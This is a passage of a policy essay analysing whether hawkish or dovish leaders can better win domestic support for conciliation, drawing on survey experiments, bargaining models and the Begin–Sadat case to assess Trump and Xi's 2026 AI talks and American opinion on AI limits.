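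In the May experiment, the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, with nine bases to Russia's seven. The April experiment reversed those numbers. In both experiments, the researchers randomly varied the Russian president's reputation and whether he closed one base or most of them.

| Stronger in the Arctic | Russian gesture | Average support for closing US bases | Dove's lead over hawk |
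|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Closes 1 of 7 bases | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | Closes 5 of 7 bases | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | Closes 1 of 9 bases | 18% | 3 points, not significant |
| Russia | Closes 7 of 9 bases | 44% | 6 points |

When the United States was stronger and Russia closed one base, about 30% of respondents wanted to reciprocate if the Russian president was a hawk and 46% if he was a dove. They were 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. When Russia was stronger, the gap in trust was just as wide, but it hardly affected whether respondents wanted to reciprocate. Few Americans wanted to close bases while Russia stayed ahead, however sincere its president seemed.

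#### Why larger gestures did not close the gap

Mattes and Weeks expected a hawk to convince Americans as fully as a dove would by making a bigger sacrifice. An example with invented numbers shows why this reasoning is sound. Suppose Americans initially think a Russian hawk has a 0.2 chance of wanting peace and a Russian dove 0.6. A leader who wants peace closes one base with probability 0.5, and a leader who doesn't, with probability 0.1. After seeing a base close, Americans should put the chance that the hawk wants peace at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08), or 0.56, and the dove's at 0.88.

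Closing most of the bases is much more dangerous for a plotter. If a non-plotter would do it with probability 0.25 and a plotter with probability 0.01, the hawk's figure rises to 0.86 and the dove's to 0.97. The gap shrinks from about 33 points to 11 because people already trusted the dove, so its figure had less room to rise.

Real respondents did not reason this way. In the May experiment, the gap in perceived sincerity was 31 points after the small gesture and 28 after the large one. The dove's lead in support for reciprocating was 16 points after the small gesture and 12 after the large one, a difference that chance could easily explain. In April, the lead was larger after the large gesture. Larger gestures won more support for both kinds of leader, but the averages in the table imply that in May a hawk who closed five bases got about 39% support, less than a dove who closed one. A hawk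 might still overcome this disadvantage with a larger sacrifice than any in the experiments, though few leaders would risk it.

#### Weighing the handicap abroad against the advantage at home

In their earlier experiment, Mattes and Weeks found that conciliation raised disapproval at home by 23 points more for a dove than for a hawk. Subtracting the 16 points that a hawk loses abroad would not give the hawk's net advantage, because the first figure measures a president's job rating and the second measures support for closing bases. Support at home and abroad also combines by multiplication, since an overture fails if either country rejects it.

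If the May percentages were the chances that a rival would reciprocate, a dove's chance would be about one and a half times a hawk's. A hawk with an 80% chance of winning consent at home would then have a 24% chance of getting both consent and reciprocation, compared with 18% for a dove with a 40% chance at home. A dove with a 60% chance at home would do better than the hawk, at 28%. Governments do not reciprocate in proportion to opinion polls, so these figures only illustrate that a hawk's advantage at home can outweigh the disadvantage abroad if it is large, but may not if it is modest.

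All the respondents were Americans judging the leader of a non-democracy. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how Americans would receive an overture from Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping than of how Beijing would receive one from a hawkish American. Mattes and Weeks expect people in other countries, including dictatorships, to be just as suspicious of foreign hawks, but did not test this. They found that respondents who resembled political elites in age, education, income and similar traits reacted like everyone else, but actual officials have intelligence reports and can question the other government in private.

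In the April results, respondents whose country was weaker refused to reciprocate a small gesture, whoever made it. If people in other countries react similarly, this suggests that a rival that feels weaker than the United States will not reciprocate a small American concession, even if a dovish president offers it.

### What a rival can get from each

A foreign government also cares about the terms of a deal. In *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, Clare (2014) argues that an adversary has reason to concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because a dove who returns from the talks with nothing may lose office to someone harder to deal with. Clare's statistical results support the argument.

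Melnick and Smith work out when this holds in a model of bargaining before and after an election. A deal requires the home country to make a concession *x* between 0 and 1. The home leader's payoff is *b* − *x*², where *b* is the value of having a deal. In their example, *b* is 1/2 for a dove and 1/4 for a hawk, and the foreign power can ask for a concession of 1/3 or 2/3. The hawk gains 5/36 from a deal at 1/3 but loses 7/36 from one at 2/3. The dove gains 1/18 even from a deal at 2/3. Without an election, the foreign power would therefore ask the dove for 2/3 and the hawk for 1/3.

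The election matters because a new leader may inherit a deal and try to renegotiate it.

| Deal before the election | Concession if voters elect the dove | Concession if voters elect the hawk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

A hawk who inherits the deal at 2/3 would rather have no deal, so the hawk's threat to walk out is believable, whereas a dove making the same threat would be bluffing. The foreign power would rather keep an agreement without concessions than lose it, so it gives way completely to the hawk.

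Voters who look ahead can see that they gain most from electing a hawk when a bad deal is in force, and nothing when a moderate one is. This gives the foreign power a reason to ask a dove for less, much as Clare argues, since demanding too much may bring in a hawk who undoes the deal. A hawk already in office may turn down a moderate deal that benefits both countries, because signing it would remove voters' reason to prefer a hawk. In extreme cases, the hawk accepts worse terms than a dove would in order to run for re-election as the only person who can improve them.

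Melnick and Smith get these perverse results only if voters look ahead. They use the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as an example. Obama negotiated it, Trump attacked it as a candidate and withdrew from it in May 2018, and in 2021 Iranians elected a more hawkish president, Ebrahim Raisi. A rival that remembers this might prefer to sign with a hawk, even on worse terms, because later hawks should find that deal harder to abandon. But Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty, which Reagan had signed, so a hawk's signature doesn't always protect a deal.

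#### Why hawks may still make fewer agreements

Leaders usually do what their reputations predict. *Hawks and Doves Reconsidered*, a study of disputes that democracies started between 1951 and 2000, argues that parties and candidates credibly announce their foreign policy before an election and that leaders then follow it. Left-wing leaders have also tended to commit their countries to more multilateral treaties than centrist and right-wing leaders have, though not on every subject. Being left-wing is, however, only a rough proxy for being dovish.

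These patterns are compatible with the experiments in which Americans preferred a hawk's conciliation to a dove's, because the two kinds of research measure different things. The researchers scripted President Richards's decision to withdraw his troops, whereas a real hawk often would not withdraw them. If hawks propose peace a quarter as often as doves and succeed twice as often when they do, doves will still make twice as many agreements. A hawk could therefore be the leader best able to sell a given agreement at home but the least likely to produce one. Clare's results concern a third quantity, the concessions that a leader wins from the adversary.

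### Elected hawks and unelected doves

Reagan's credibility at home only partly explains the INF Treaty, since Gorbachev made most of the concessions. Goldfien starts from this puzzle. He argues that whether a hawk's credibility or a dove's motivation matters more depends on electoral accountability, the degree to which voters can reward or remove a leader.

An elected leader needs the public's trust, so Goldfien expects hawks to make peace more reliably in democracies. Where the public has no vote, a leader hardly needs to convince it, so a dove can act on a sincere wish to cooperate. The most likely peacemakers are therefore an elected hawk and an unelected dove.

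A foreign government negotiating with a democracy should prefer a hawk, who can get the agreement accepted at home. If it is negotiating with a dictator, it should prefer a dove, because it worries less about acceptance and more about whether he really wants peace. Goldfien's example is Israel in the 1990s, which made peace with the dovish King Hussein of Jordan but not with the hawkish Hafez al-Assad of Syria.

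Some dictators do answer to generals or party leaders, but Goldfien is right that a hawk has no special credibility with such a well-informed audience. A dove may still not be free to act, because colleagues who know all the facts may oppose an agreement that takes away their weapons, money or influence, as Gorbachev's officers did. Even if reputation doesn't matter in such a regime, the leader still has to win over or defeat the people who could remove him.

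#### Begin and Sadat

Egypt and Israel had been enemies since Israel's foundation in 1948. Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser died in 1970, and his vice president, Anwar Sadat, took over without facing an election. At Nasser's funeral, Sadat told the American representative that he wanted peace and would go "to any lengths to achieve it". A few months later he surprised two visiting American diplomats with a detailed plan for an accord with Israel that would reopen the Suez Canal.

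Sadat also attacked Israel in October 1973, which makes it harder to call him a dove. Goldfien classifies leaders by their beliefs before and early in their time in power, not by what they did later, and he describes Sadat's wider policy as persistent outreach to Israel. The war may have helped that policy. Egypt's early successes undermined the sense of invulnerability Israel had gained from its 1967 victory, and Sadat became the most cooperative of the region's leaders in Kissinger's talks after the war.

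In 1975 Sadat complained to the American ambassador that Israel had no leader who could guide its public. According to Kissinger, Sadat believed that a strong Israeli leader, rather than an affable one, would make peace. Two years later Israelis elected Menachem Begin, who had led the Irgun, an underground paramilitary group. *Time* called him a "superhawk", and the CIA expected a major shift in Israeli policy.

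Sadat made the first moves. In September 1977 he sent his deputy prime minister, Hassan Touhami, to Morocco for a secret meeting with Moshe Dayan, a senior minister in Begin's government. After that meeting Sadat seems to have believed for the first time that peace was within reach. In November he flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to revive talks that had stalled over procedure.

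Public opinion did little to hold Sadat back. When students demonstrated against the trip to Jerusalem, security men broke up the protests. More than one foreign minister and other senior aides resigned during the peace process, but Sadat carried on, largely acting as his own foreign minister. William Quandt, one of the American negotiators, thought Sadat "did not seem to be worried" about opinion at home.

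Begin, by contrast, was a rigid and legalistic negotiator who had to persuade a parliament and a public. In his first peace plan, he already offered to withdraw from most of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured from Egypt in 1967. The political scientist Yaacov Bar-Siman-Tov, whom Goldfien quotes, found that Israelis generally thought the concessions reasonable. They reasoned that if Begin had accepted them despite his beliefs, there must be no other choice, which is almost exactly the economists' argument about hawks.

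Carter mediated the agreement that Begin and Sadat reached at Camp David in September 1978, and they signed a peace treaty the following March. Israel left Sinai, which became a demilitarised zone, while Egypt established normal relations and opened the canal to Israeli ships. Just before the Knesset voted on the Camp David accords, 75% of Israelis supported them and 78% supported the concessions to Egypt. The two countries have not fought a war since, though relations never became warm.

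The years before 1977 allow a rough comparison between Begin and his Labor predecessors. Sadat made overtures to Labor governments for years but got only limited agreements to separate the two armies, while with Begin he got a treaty in less than two years. But other things had also changed, including the American president, who now wanted a broader settlement. Sadat also proved willing to make a separate peace that played down the Palestinians' national claims, which let Begin avoid concessions he considered unacceptable. An Israeli dove might have sold the same terms to a public that had just watched Sadat speak in its parliament.

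Sadat's visit also fits what Mattes and Weeks found about foreign doves. Begin and his ministers told one another afterwards that Sadat was sincere, and the Israeli public's enthusiasm gave the government another reason to negotiate. The secret meeting in Morocco may have mattered as much. Unlike survey respondents, an envoy can test a hawk's intentions in private, so a reputation for toughness may hurt a leader less in confidential talks than in a public appeal.

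Sadat was also less free than he looked. A dictator who ignores the public doesn't risk losing an election, but he may risk being killed. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat at a military parade in October 1981, and his peace with Israel was among their grievances.

Goldfien selected his two main cases because in each an elected hawk and an unelected dove had ended a rivalry. This lets him trace how each leader's position helped, and the fact that the pattern appears in two such different conflicts is some evidence for his theory. But two successes cannot show that this pairing succeeds more often than others, so he recommends a count of all rivalries.

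### Whether Xi fits the pattern

Xi meets one of Goldfien's conditions, since Chinese voters cannot remove him and the national legislature abolished the two-term limit on his presidency in 2018. But he is hard to describe as a dove. In September 2015 he said in Washington that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but China later installed missiles on its outposts there. Americans who remember this have reason to doubt a conciliatory gesture from him, as respondents doubted the Russian hawk.

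Goldfien does not classify Xi as a hawk or a dove. He writes that it may take a relatively hawkish Western leader to end the rivalries with China and Russia, but that "the emergence of dovish leaders" in Moscow or Beijing could matter just as much. The word "emergence" suggests that he sees none in either capital now. By his theory, a hawk in Washington would then meet only one of the two favourable conditions, because the rival would still lack a dovish leader.

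Xi's power may let him accept limits on Chinese weapons, but it does not give him a reason to. If he dominates his colleagues as Sadat did, he could agree without much fear of a public backlash. If he depends on senior officers and party leaders, he would have to persuade people who know the military balance as well as he does, and his record as a hawk would not help him much. He would not need a Chinese version of the Nixon effect in either case.

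A hawkish Xi would probably make an American president's reputation more important. Gorbachev's popularity with Americans would have helped any president who signed a treaty with him. When Americans distrust a rival, they have to rely more on their own president's judgement. Mattes and Weeks suggest that the best combination may be a hawk in the country where the barriers to peace are high and a dove where they are low. If the barriers are high in both countries, peace might therefore need two hawks, although hawks are the least inclined to make the first move.

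US-China history gives some reason to think that two hawks can improve relations. Mao, a hawk who had sent troops to fight Americans in Korea, received Nixon in 1972. Seven years later Carter, a dove, established full relations with a China led by Deng Xiaoping, whose failed overture to India puts him on Mattes and Weeks's list of hawks who tried and failed to conciliate a rival. Goldfien's theory implies that an elected dove and an unelected hawk should be the least promising pair, but it is a theory about likelihoods and allows for exceptions.

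Mao and Deng both had a strong reason to want better relations with the United States, because they feared the Soviet Union. That shared enemy made China willing to cooperate, as a dovish leader in Beijing might otherwise have done. Xi would need a comparable reason to accept AI limits, and his public statements on AI in 2026 are weak evidence of whether he has one.

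## Trump and Xi on AI in 2026

In 2026 Xi said several times that AI must stay under human control, while Trump argued against restricting it because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. The two presidents met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to keep talking about AI, to open a channel for AI incidents and, according to Trump's treasury secretary, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Nothing they agreed would slow AI development. The year therefore provides some evidence of how Americans react when a president with a tough record befriends Xi, but very little evidence of whether he could persuade them to accept limits that would slow AI development.

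### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump's visit to Beijing on 14 and 15 May was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced afterwards that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and judged that strategic competition was unchanged.

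By July the two governments were planning official talks on AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in the AI race. Mattes and Weeks found a similar suspicion among Americans, who doubted that a foreign hawk making a friendly gesture really wanted peace.

AI safety became a prominent issue in Washington just before Xi's return visit. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. The next day Trump said "We can put guardrails", but he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins", ABC News reported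 in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

Trump took the same position at the United Nations in the week of Xi's visit. He opposed limiting AI development, which he considered critical to American technological superiority, according to Enikos (2026), a Greek news site summarising a *Politico* story. He also announced that US government documents would now call the technology "super intelligence".

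Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the day of the main talks, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described these as the first comments in which the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. But both men had rebuffed recent calls from American technology executives to slow down, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

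Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and kept to the same positions. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). They expected to meet a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the two governments agreed

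The White House set out the September results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the main points quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange would take place by November. They also agreed on a communication channel for SI incidents.

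Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before, when the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

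Chinese officials described the outcome a little differently. The fullest official accounts are the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and Foreign Minister Wang Yi's briefing in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
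| Talks on AI | A newly established dialogue, with the next exchange by November | The two countries can "continue their dialogue on AI" |
| Incidents | A communication channel, with no definition of an incident | No mention in Wang's briefing |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same, and to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI |
| Name | Both countries will say "super intelligence" | Xi and Wang say "AI" |
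| Pace of development | No limit | No limit |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had announced the channel, so Wang's omission does not mean that China had rejected it. There seems to be less agreement on the new name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, but Xi's ministry kept using the old one.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen within the deadline, but a conversation between presidents may not be what the White House meant by an exchange.

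The agreement on military AI rests on what Bessent told CNBC on 20 November. He gave two versions, both reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026). In the first, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second would let an officer approve the start of a campaign and leave every later choice to software. Eight days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

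This rule is among the mildest limits on AI. Bessent presented it as requiring no sacrifice from the United States, saying it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. Hawks have to take very little on trust to accept an agreement presented this way.

### Whether Trump counts as a hawk

Trump has long confronted China over trade. He began a tariff war in his first term, and in April 2025 he raised tariffs on Chinese goods to more than 100% before agreeing to a truce. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described his second term as marked by "hard-line tactics" towards China, both economic and military.

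Trump's officials kept up the pressure on China even around the friendly summit in May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions on three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces, and on refineries that had bought Iranian oil. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI. Two days before Trump landed, federal prosecutors unsealed charges accusing the mayor of a California city of acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

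Trump himself sounded quite different in Shenzhen, where he called Xi "my friend" and assured him that there would never be a problem while the two of them ran their countries. They held hands and briefly hugged (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). By then they had agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs and extended the trade truce to January 2027. Trump had also loosened some controls on selling AI chips to China, which gave critics their best evidence that he was soft. He tightened chip restrictions again shortly before Shenzhen.

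Trump's reputation is more mixed than that of Nixon, who had not spent years praising Mao before he went to Beijing. Scholars already disagreed about Trump's reputation in 2018, when he agreed to meet Kim Jong Un. A voter could reasonably see him as both a hawk on trade and an admirer of Xi.

Trump's views on AI are much clearer. He wants the United States to win the race and dislikes proposals to restrict AI. If he ever said that AI had become too dangerous to develop without limits, people would have good reason to take the warning seriously because, like the biased adviser in Calvert's argument, he would be speaking against his own leanings.

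The case for an agreement with China also depends on whether Beijing would keep it, and Trump's assurances about that would probably count for less. Someone who thought he was too fond of Xi, or too eager for a trade deal, could trust his judgement about the danger of AI but not about China.

The invented numbers from the first section show how much this doubt could matter. There, a hawk proposed a safe deal with probability 0.5 and an unsafe one with probability 0.05, so voters who saw a proposal put the chance that it was safe at 0.87. Now suppose that three times in ten the hawk will sign whatever is on the table, perhaps to please a friend or to win orders for American farmers, and otherwise behaves as before. The probability that he proposes a safe deal rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. For an unsafe deal it rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335. Voters who start by giving a deal a 0.4 chance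 of being safe should then arrive at

(0.4 × 0.65) / (0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.335) = 0.56

That is only slightly better than the dove's 0.51. If the hawk signs for other reasons only one time in ten, the figure is 0.72. A fairly small suspicion about his motives can therefore remove most of a hawk's advantage, no matter how tough he is otherwise.

Trump is best described as a hawk on AI limits, though whether he is a China hawk is disputed. In 2026 he mostly acted as people expected on AI, opposing restrictions before, during and after the September summit. Only his friendliness towards Xi and the understanding on military AI came close to going against his reputation.

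### How Congress and the voters reacted

#### Republicans

Steve Daines, a Republican senator from Montana, praised the September summit for bringing stability to a relationship he called "too big to fail". He added that the United States must keep leading in AI. His praise is little evidence of how hawks felt, because Daines, who once worked in China for Procter & Gamble, has long favoured engagement with Beijing.

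Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon, gave a better sign of Republican tolerance when he complained that Republicans had blocked his resolution against China's intimidation of its critics abroad while Xi was visiting. The resolution had support in both parties and had already passed in committee. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) also reported that several conservatives, including Ted Cruz and Roger Wicker, signed a letter asking Trump to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities, but they did not ask him to stop talking to Xi.

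The party's China hawks put more effort into legislation than into criticising the talks. Tom Cotton of Arkansas proposed requiring advanced chips to carry location tracking, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wanted to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to adversaries. Wicker, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, agreed to add Cotton's bill to the annual defence bill. A House committee had approved a similar bill in March by 42 votes to 0.

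These proposals would leave less for Trump to decide alone, which could suggest that hawks did not fully trust him. Cotton's bill has a more innocent explanation, since the administration was itself trying to stop chip smuggling. Still, senators confident that the president would never trade away an advantage would have less need to protect it by law.

The Heritage Foundation (2026) issued a similar warning before Xi arrived, urging Trump to make clear that arms sales to Taiwan were not "bargaining leverage" in any negotiation with Beijing. Conservatives had also feared that Nixon would bargain over Taiwan, and Kissinger's secret promises to Zhou show that they had good reason.

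The administration tried to reassure people who disliked international rules. After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that dialogue could not "be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Nixon had sent Haig to tell conservatives that Moscow was not fooling him. Kratsios had an easier job because he only had to promise that the talks would not produce the kind of agreement hawks feared.

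Republicans in Congress kept pressing for a faster AI race. In June, members of both parties used a hearing to support keeping America's lead in AI, according to Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026). Two senior House Republicans called on Trump to back low-cost American models and warned that China's growing dominance threatens US economic security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Trump's meetings with Xi do not seem to have made Republicans more interested in restraint, though he had not asked them to show any.

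#### Democrats

Just before the September summit, Maria Cantwell of Washington state and 16 other Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). These proposals went far beyond anything Trump and Xi agreed to.

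Other Democrats attacked the president for weakness the same week. Charles Schumer accused him of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race" and said he was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Ron Wyden of Oregon said he was "giving away the store". A White House spokesman replied that Democrats had stood by while the Biden administration let critical technology flow abroad.

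A senator can consistently support both a mutual pause and keeping chips from China, but would have to choose between them if a president negotiated a pause that also let China have some chips. Trump could not count on the support that Nixon got from Democrats such as Mansfield and Kennedy. The 17 senators had committed to the idea of an AI agreement, but they were only about a third of Senate Democrats, and the party's Senate leader was already accusing Trump of giving China too much.

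#### The midterm elections

Republicans lost seats in the midterm elections on 3 November, between the Washington and Shenzhen meetings. The losses are weak evidence of what voters thought about Trump's dealings with Xi. AI was an election issue, but much of the anger was about data centres, which people in both parties blamed for rising electricity bills and the loss of water and farmland. Trump kept supporting data centres while candidates from both parties distanced themselves from them. If AI lost him votes, that support is a likelier reason than the dialogue with Xi, because few voters could have described the dialogue's terms.

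A deal with Xi may even have looked like a way for Trump to recover politically. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, thought the two sides could agree on Chinese purchases of American crops more easily than on anything to do with AI or chips. According to Ng's report, a crop deal could help Trump at home after the midterms, particularly in farming states.

There is no clear sign that the AI talks hurt anyone politically. One would expect this if Trump had a hawk's advantage, but also if any other president had agreed to so little.

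### Republicans who worry about AI

In September, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was more cautious about AI than Trump, though they differed mostly in tone. Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that the technology "doesn't run away", and he called for a meeting of industry leaders, which he described as a top priority. But he also told people not to panic, and he shared Trump's concern about losing America's edge over China.

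Some Republicans had gone much further a year earlier. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that companies submit their most advanced AI systems to federal testing before release, to check for dangers including a loss of human control. The next month Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that doing so was safe and the public strongly supported it.

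Hawley and Bannon are both fierce critics of Beijing, so their worries about AI are hard to dismiss as dovish. But they were calling for restrictions on American companies, which a senator can support while opposing any deal with Xi. Some China hawks might prefer a law that Washington can enforce by itself to an agreement that depends on Chinese compliance. Both men took these positions before the 2026 meetings, so Trump's diplomacy cannot have persuaded them.

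### Biden's understanding with Xi

Two years before Shenzhen, Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reached a similar understanding with Xi. They met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

| | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026 |
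|---|---|---|
| What humans must control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or only major operations |
| How Americans learned of it | A White House statement | Bessent's television interview |
| Method of checking | None announced | None announced |
| Senate vote | None | None |
| President's position | Leaving office in two months | Two years left in his term |

Biden's understanding was narrower than Trump's but clearer. It committed the United States to nothing new, because the Pentagon had adopted the same rule for American nuclear weapons in 2022. Trump's covers more decisions under Bessent's broader wording, but less than it first appears to under the other wording.

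The Lima understanding shows that a president does not have to be Trump, or a Republican, to agree with Xi on a mild rule for military AI. Cukierman and Tommasi's theory would predict this for such a small step.

Comparing the two receptions cannot show whether a hawk has an advantage, though. Trump had won the presidential election eleven days before the Lima meeting, and Biden would not face voters again, so they could not punish him for it. Biden was also not clearly a dove on China, since he had kept most of Trump's first-term tariffs and imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips.

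## Which administration could sell AI limits with China

Writers on the left and the right have compared Trump's talks with Xi to Cold War summits, but most cite Nixon or Reagan to show that enemies can make deals, and few discuss who could sell a deal at home. In May 2026 Patrick Dugan, an AI researcher writing in the conservative *Western Journal*, likened the AI talks to Nixon's meeting with Mao and looked forward to a "Big Beautiful Treaty". The same month, an article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cited Reagan's meeting with Gorbachev at Reykjavik. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reports that in September Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, told Trump to follow Reagan's example. In a post on 20 September, Sanders (2026) asked for "a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on super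 intelligence".

The closest argument to the original claim about Nixon comes from a critic of Trump. In *Donald Trump's Nixon Moment That Wasn't*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Thomas Wright (2026) argued after the Beijing summit that Trump was getting away politically with a soft policy on China that would damage the country. He wrote that Republican hawks would have savaged a Democrat for it but were "cowed by Trump". Wright worked on Biden's National Security Council and had reason to resent the double standard. His account also differs from the economists' theory, because hawks who keep quiet out of fear have not learned anything about whether the policy is safe.

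NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, a newsletter from July 2026, applies the logic to an adviser, the AI policy analyst Jeremie Harris, who is known as a China hawk. Harris had said on his podcast that a treaty with China was "going to have to be on the table". The newsletter's writer had long wanted such a treaty and thought the remark mattered politically because it came from a hawk.

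Other writers think Trump could get a deal for reasons unrelated to trust at home. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) pointed to his transactional style and his lack of interest in spreading liberal values, which removes one source of friction with Beijing. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's former director of AI strategy, wrote in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) that "if anyone can achieve this, it is President Trump", mainly because of his leverage. Any ranking of future presidents by what they could sell to Americans is therefore an inference from the nuclear cases.

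### Two reputations instead of one

A senator considering a nuclear treaty wanted to know whether cutting weapons was wise and whether Moscow would cheat. A president who had spent his career distrusting Moscow and voting for missiles could reassure the senator on both. Reagan was an exception, though few people noticed. He distrusted Moscow but wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

Toughness towards China and reluctance to restrict AI often don't go together. UnHerd divides Washington's China hawks into those who want to "Accelerate America" and those who want to "Obstruct China". Both groups want to keep Beijing from reaching superintelligence first, but the more officials fear advanced AI itself, the more they prefer holding China back to racing ahead. People who want rapid development can also be relaxed about China. According to Wright, the chipmaker Nvidia spent a year lobbying to keep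 selling its most advanced chips there.

When a president known for disliking AI restrictions proposes limits, voters learn that the danger is probably serious. If the president is instead known for distrusting Beijing, they learn that China can probably be held to the terms.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose a deal is sound only if AI is dangerous enough to justify it and China will comply, and a president proposes it only when satisfied on both points. On each point, a president inclined to doubt is satisfied with probability 0.5 if the facts favour a deal and 0.05 if they do not, the figures used earlier for a hawk. For a president inclined to believe, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.6, the figures used earlier for a dove. Voters are initially 80% sure that AI is dangerous enough and 40% sure that China will comply, and they treat the two points as independent.

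| President | Chance of proposing a sound deal | Voters' belief that a proposed deal is sound |
|---|---|---|
| China hawk who opposes AI restrictions | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| China hawk who favours AI restrictions | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| China dove who opposes AI restrictions | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| China dove who favours AI restrictions | 0.90 | 0.44 |

If the pivotal senator wants to be 70% sure, only the two China hawks succeed, and the one who favours AI restrictions delivers almost twice as many sound deals as the one who opposes them. Voters who already fear AI don't need a converted sceptic to convince them of the danger. If they started out only 40% sure of it, the hawk who favours restrictions would bring them to just 45%, and only the hawk who opposes restrictions would clear the 70% threshold, at 76%. So which president is best able to sell limits depends on how worried Americans already are.

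### How worried Americans are

Americans are quite worried about AI, and Republicans only somewhat less than Democrats. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, asked what they prioritised most "when it comes to AI".

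| Answer | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Prioritise safety | *Trump and AI* | 76% | 80% | 73% |
| Prioritise innovation | *Trump and AI* | 12% | 10% | 18% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 19% | 4% | 40% |

The margins of error in the AP-NORC survey are 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans (AP-NORC (2026)). The gap between the parties is therefore real, but the Republican majority is not certain. The choice respondents were given between safety and innovation did not include a drawback such as losing ground to China.

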